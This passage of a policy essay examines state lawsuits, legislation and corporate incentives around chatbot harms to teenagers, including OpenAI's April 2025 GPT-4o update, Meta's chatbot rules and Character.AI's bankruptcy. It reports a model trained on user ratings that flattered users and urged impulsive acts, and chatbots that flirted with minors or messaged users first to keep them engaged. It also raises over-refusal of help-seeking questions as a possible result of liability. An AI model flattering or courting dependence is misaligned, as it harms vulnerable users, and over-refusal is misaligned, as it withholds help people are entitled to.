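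Oregon followed on November 17 with a complaint that seeks at least $2.035 billion and accuses OpenAI of willfully misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm it. The state also argues that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass and that parents received no alerts when conversations turned to topics such as suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI says alerts start only about three hours after a parent links an account, so Oregon may have to show how long any test accounts had been linked.

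OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit. Oregon could still sue because consumer protection law lets a state challenge a misleading claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Six days later, Oregon and Virginia used the same kind of law against X and xAI over Grok.

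In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and will add more. It told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. The company wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Its usage figures don't refute the allegations, because an average of 15 minutes could include a small number of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours. None of the October or November allegations has been tested at trial.

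A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT for Teens as safer, parents would be less misled, but their children would be no better protected. This is one reason the states also want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

The states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Neither courts nor developers can test a model's aims the way a court can check whether a parent's alert arrives within an hour. Read literally, the demand could ban the development of such models until researchers find a way to demonstrate alignment. A judge may also doubt that misleading parents about a chatbot justifies an order about research on future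 models.

### A general duty or a list of rules?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for it and publish the results. The group argues that the pressure to keep users engaged will override voluntary safeguards. It cites leaked documents that describe Meta's contractors training chatbots to message users first, to improve "re-engagement and user retention". It also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. A company can't prevent this by improving its own product, but an industry-wide law could.

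Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, prefers rules for specific, documented problems. Nearly 100 state chatbot bills existed by August 2026, and Ambrose thinks many of them rely on vague definitions of harm. ITIF supports rules on children's conversations about suicide, disclosure of paid content, and clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services. It advises against restricting content, regulating time limits, relying on warning labels, or "scapegoating" sycophancy. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol, the kind of measure ITIF supports, but also a notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, the kind of label it advises against relying on.

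Under a duty of care, lawmakers don't have to predict each new harm. A legislator in 2022 would probably not have thought to ban a chatbot from urging a lonely teenager to keep talking to it. But a company can't be sure what will satisfy a court years later, so its safest response might be to refuse every question about depression, including questions from teenagers looking for help.

Free speech groups object for a related reason. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors and then make platforms suppress it. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression similarly objected to the House bill, arguing that the government may punish people who misuse a service but may not redesign the places where people speak. This argument is more persuasive for a social network,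 where the law would affect what users say to one another, than for a chatbot designed to imitate a girlfriend. But adults and teenagers also have an interest in what they can read, and a chatbot company that fears lawsuits has little reason to defend that interest.

The privacy objection applies to narrow rules too, because any special duty toward minors gives a company a reason to find out who is a minor. The House bill doesn't explicitly require age checks, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicts that services will turn to driver's licenses, passports, facial scans or analysis of users' activity. Ansari similarly argues that monitoring each question a person asks affects their privacy far more than checking how a company trained its model. SB 243 limits the problem by applying its special duties only to known minors, but this leaves some children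 unprotected.

Mullin (2026) objects that the Senate's CHATBOT Act would force one parenting model on every family. A single model would serve some families badly. For example, a required notice to a parent could endanger a suicidal teenager whose father is abusive, unless Congress wrote in an exception.

Narrow rules seem the better place to start for suicide, because clinicians broadly agree that a chatbot should withhold instructions and offer a way to reach human help. The case for a general duty is stronger for emotional dependence, since nobody has written a precise rule that separates a warm chatbot from a harmful one. Companies would have less incentive to make their chatbots refuse too much if the duty covered only foreseeable and serious harm, and if they could use good test results as a defense.

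### What a compliance report leaves out

From July 1, 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from these reports.

SB 243 doesn't require companies to report how many conversations called for a referral, so the state can't tell what share of them a company missed. Suppose one company reports 1,000,000 referrals and another reports 300,000. If users expressed suicidal thoughts in 2,000,000 of the first company's conversations and 320,000 of the second's, the first missed half and the second only about 6 percent, though the first would look more careful from its referral count. OpenAI and the Institute can't settle their dispute over hotline referrals because they lack the same figure.

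A company with a good protocol can also have a bad chatbot. A banner with a helpline number may satisfy the requirement to refer a user to help, even if the chatbot's reply beneath it encourages the user's despair. SB 243 partly addresses this by leaving a company's other legal duties in place, so a company that fully complied with it could still lose a case like *Garcia*.

Published protocols are still useful because testers can compare them with what the chatbot does. If a company promises to refer every suicidal user for help and often doesn't, a state could use the promise as evidence of deception. This risk gives companies a reason to write vague protocols, and the law requires only that they publish "details".

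Publishing test results, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would fill some of these gaps, but a company that writes its own test can choose prompts its product handles well. To make results comparable, a regulator would have to set the prompts for every company and keep some secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

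## Can trust and safety teams change commercial incentives?

Published test results and lawsuits can make harm more expensive, but a company still decides what to build mainly by what it expects to earn. Sceptics doubt that safety staff can do much about that. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI company's revenue depends on growth and use.
2. Some features that increase use also increase harm.
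3. Safety teams control neither those features nor the signals that the company trains its models on.
4. Safety teams can therefore limit the damage but can't remove its cause.

### Does more use mean more money?

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all OpenAI employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The same month, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional dependence.

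However, more hours per user don't always make a company more money. Every reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so a heavy user on a flat subscription can lose it money. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 10 cents. Someone who chats for 20 hours a month leaves the company with $18, while someone who chats for 250 hours costs it $5 more than they pay. With this pricing, the company wants people to keep subscribing but gains nothing from longer chats.

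Advertising reverses this by making the most dependent users the most profitable. If the company earns 15 cents an hour from ads instead, the 20-hour user brings in $1 a month after computing costs and the 250-hour user brings in $12.50.

OpenAI was considering ads in ChatGPT by December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that Altman put the chatbot's quality first and delayed other projects. Executives decide how a product earns money, but their decision affects how hard a safety team must later argue for a break reminder.

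### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update shows how a company can unintentionally train a model to be more harmful. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

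OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Adding this signal, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

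The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares reactions to the new and old versions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, though staff also tested replies about subjects such as suicide. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

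The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

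The Times investigation gave a less forgiving account. According to The Decoder's summary, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B test because users returned more often. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved the release to prioritize engagement. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If so, executives underrated a vague concern rather than overriding a specific warning, and a better test might have prevented the mistake. In both accounts, the people who were worried could not stop the launch.

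The episode is good evidence that a more agreeable chatbot can attract more use, but weaker evidence of how much harm this update did, because an A/B test of return visits doesn't measure delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people had begun emailing Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT in March, before the update. The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

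A better experiment would randomly assign people to more and less agreeable versions of a chatbot and measure both how often they return and how they are doing weeks later. The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is no substitute, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user preferences, gathered from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these signals scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. The signals apparently made the model more popular without making it much more capable. A trust and safety team that writes usage policies and reviews flagged chats has no obvious say over these signals.

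### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules?

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed a chatbot to write a false article about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

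Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, and so had its chief ethicist. These reviewers had control over very small details. For example, if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Giving the reviewers more power would not have protected children, because they had already accepted the rules.

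Other Meta employees objected to what the company was building. Documents that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions (Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026)). Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parents to be able to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted.

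New Mexico chose which messages to quote, and Stone denied the state's claims, as IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* notes. But Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, a few weeks before the scheduled trial. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped bring about a change that the employees could not, although Meta may have had other reasons.

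The leaked documents on Meta's chatbots that message users first also describe limits. A chatbot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and could then send just one follow-up, The Decoder reports. These limits would prevent a stream of unwanted messages, but they would also direct the follow-ups at people who already talk to the chatbot, some of whom may be growing dependent on it.

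### OpenAI's adult mode

Critics inside OpenAI had more success opposing erotica. Altman announced on X in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. He did so without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

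OpenAI's age detection also mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so the feature could have been open to as many as 12 million of them. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests investors may have been decisive. Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". That week OpenAI had told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. In September, the feature still had no launch date (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para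 adultos* (2026)).

By then, OpenAI had fired one prominent opponent of "adult mode". Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, was dismissed in early January after the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Beiermeister had warned colleagues that safeguards against child exploitation were inadequate. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns (Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason, her dismissal could discourage other employees from objecting.

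It's also impossible to know whether the staff and advisers would have prevailed without the investors, but their findings gave investors a concrete reason to worry. Investors can easily dismiss a warning that children might see something, but they can use a 12 percent error rate to estimate how many children would see it and how many lawsuits could follow. A safety team can't set how much harm costs a company, but it can measure the harm early enough to influence people who can refuse to pay those costs.

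Meta's case shows a slower route to the same result. Managers rejected the staff's warnings, and a state later used records of those warnings against the company. This gives executives a reason to listen next time, but it could also lead them to discourage employees from putting concerns in writing.

### What customers pay for

The main reply to the sceptics is that safety is good for business. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service wants correct answers and short conversations, not flattery. OpenAI's investors also showed more interest in a "super app" for businesses, combining ChatGPT with coding assistants, than in erotica. A safety team that makes a model more reliable therefore helps sell it to businesses. But this reply doesn't cover the users most at risk, because a bank has little reason to pay for the welfare of someone who talks to ChatGPT alone at night.

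A second reply is that companies lose users' trust when their products cause harm. When the April 2025 update made OpenAI's model flatter users, the company acted within days, much faster than a court could have. But the flattery was absurd enough for people to notice. A gradual increase in users' dependence on a model is harder to see, and the users affected may oppose the remedy.

This happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o later in 2025. Some users were so attached to the old model that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. OpenAI later scheduled its retirement for February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests, partly about the newer model's colder personality. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people according to an estimate in Fortune (2026). The decision shows that a company will sometimes disappoint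 its most attached users, though doing so cost OpenAI little. The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the old model's appeal, because people who didn't pay had lost access to it.

OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. If most teenagers use it briefly, OpenAI doesn't need long, intimate conversations to keep them as users. But if 1 percent of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average while accounting for a fifth of all the time teenagers spent there. In that case, OpenAI could limit very long sessions without affecting most teenagers, so the figure supports a limit at least as well as it supports leaving the product alone.

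Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that ChatGPT for Teens shows OpenAI can switch off harmful features at will and keeps them on for adults because they are profitable. This is plausible for features such as Quiet Hours, but less so for the chatbot's personality, because the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the rule against implying that it has feelings had little visible effect on replies to teenagers. OpenAI may not know how to switch off the chatbot's warmth without making it worse at other things.

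### Meta's $18 billion settlement

The largest outside pressure so far has come from lawsuits over social media. On August 26, 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta agreed to a settlement of roughly $18 billion over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), up to $17.1 billion is for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion is for Texas.

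Meta's $18 billion settlement of US lawsuits is a smaller burden than the total suggests. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to $1.8 billion a year, or about 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of roughly $165 billion. Meta had projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. That is around nine times the annual cost of the settlement. Reuters' *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits* (2026) reports that four of the states alone were expected to seek close to $200 billion.

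The limits on the product may matter more, because they apply to the features that keep teenagers online. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one. Meta must stop showing these users how many likes a post has, and must silence their notifications by default at night and during school hours. It must also offer them a feed that doesn't use their data to keep them scrolling. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

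The states also tried to account for competition. Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion of the main sum, and owes the other $5 billion only if major rivals adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). In that case, the daily limit for Meta's young users also falls from two hours to one, and the nighttime block grows to nine hours. Yet Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Meta may have wanted good publicity. It may also worry more about teenagers opening another app when they reach their Instagram limit than about paying the extra $5 billion.

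Critics think the settlement is too weak. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said it omits child protections that his state already won at trial (Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reports that Meta had said it would have to withdraw from the state if a court ordered it to verify ages, as New Mexico demanded. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Newsday that only Congress can make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

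None of the terms California lists deals specifically with chatbots. A two-hour limit on Instagram wouldn't necessarily affect a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot in another app. But the settlement shows that states can obtain both payments and limits on a product's design, and eight states sued OpenAI less than two months later.

### What bankrupted Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued the company, and Kentucky sued it in January. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls Kentucky's case the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The lawsuits may not fully explain the bankruptcy, since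 the chief executive also cited operational problems.

The company's finances suggest otherwise. The monthly figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), with the totals for the first eight months of 2026 converted to averages.

| | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | about 7.0 |
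| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Character.AI earned less in its best month than it spent on computing in an average month of 2026, even after it had cut those costs by switching to cheaper chips and open-weight models. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

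These figures don't list legal costs separately, but they put a rough upper limit on them. Computing and salaries cost about $9.5 million a month. If the company earned its record $5.3 million and lost $9 million in the same month, everything else, including lawyers, cost about $4.8 million. With lower revenue, that amount would be smaller. Ordinary legal bills were therefore probably well below the computing bill. This estimate excludes damages the company might have owed later and any revenue it lost when it barred minors from open-ended chat.

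The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that liability can change a company's behavior. It is better evidence that engagement isn't always profitable, since Character.AI lost money serving a large and devoted audience. The company responded by adding advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which gave it more reason to keep people chatting.

Disney's $20 million license fee would cover less than three months of Character.AI's losses. Dozens of state attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Otherwise, a buyer could acquire the chatbots and their users' data without being bound by the company's promises to protect minors.

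### Which remedies reach the cause?

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch veto for safety staff | Who can stop a release | The person with the veto may approve the harm |
| Different success measures | What the company trains models and rewards staff for | Dependence can look like satisfaction |
| Independent audits | Who finds out about harm | An auditor may have no power to stop it |
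| Liability | What harm costs the company | Cases are slow, and an insolvent company can't pay |
| Limits on engagement features | What the company may offer | Users can switch to a product without limits |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. That policy would have helped in April 2025 only if it had covered small updates, because OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A veto also needs to belong to someone whose bonus and promotion don't depend on the launch. Meta's approvals show what can happen when reviewers have a say but accept the company's goals. A company could require executives who overrule a safety objection to explain their decision in writing to the board.

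Changing how a company measures success gets closer to fixing the cause, because a model learns whatever the company rewards. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. A company could also track how often people in distress reach another person, or how many heavy users say they want to cut down. The new measures would have to apply to managers as well as models. Six months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, the memo attached to Turley's Code Orange still set a target for daily users.

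An auditor can make safety staff harder to ignore. At Meta, an employee whose manager dismisses a concern may soon be able to raise it with an auditor who reports to the states. At a chatbot company, an audit should cover reward signals and A/B test results as well as samples of replies. An auditor who had compared the HH results with the testers' comments would have seen before the launch that they conflicted.

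Liability gives safety staff a financial argument, but it works slowly. The states that settled with Meta in 2026 had sued in 2023. Vykhrest also distinguishes minimum compliance, where a company does only what it must to avoid liability, from risk management, where it tries to prevent as much harm as it can while meeting its goals. Lawsuits tend to encourage minimum compliance, especially when a company can satisfy a court with a warning label. A general duty of care would push companies further toward risk management.

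Limits on features address the cause most directly. A law could stop chatbots from messaging minors first, require a pause after several hours, or ban advertising to minors during conversations. These rules would remove some of the profit from dependence without anyone having to prove that a particular conversation caused a death. But a fixed time limit can cut off a student before an exam or a lonely teenager in a crisis, so it would need exceptions for schoolwork and urgent help.

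The best remedy depends on how the product makes money. For companion chatbots that carry ads, limits on features should come first, because every extra hour of use brings in revenue and a safety team that wants shorter conversations is asking the company to give some of it up. For a general assistant that earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, audits of the training signals would probably do more good. The company can often afford to fix the problems an audit measures, and safety staff with reliable figures have a reasonable chance of persuading it to do so.
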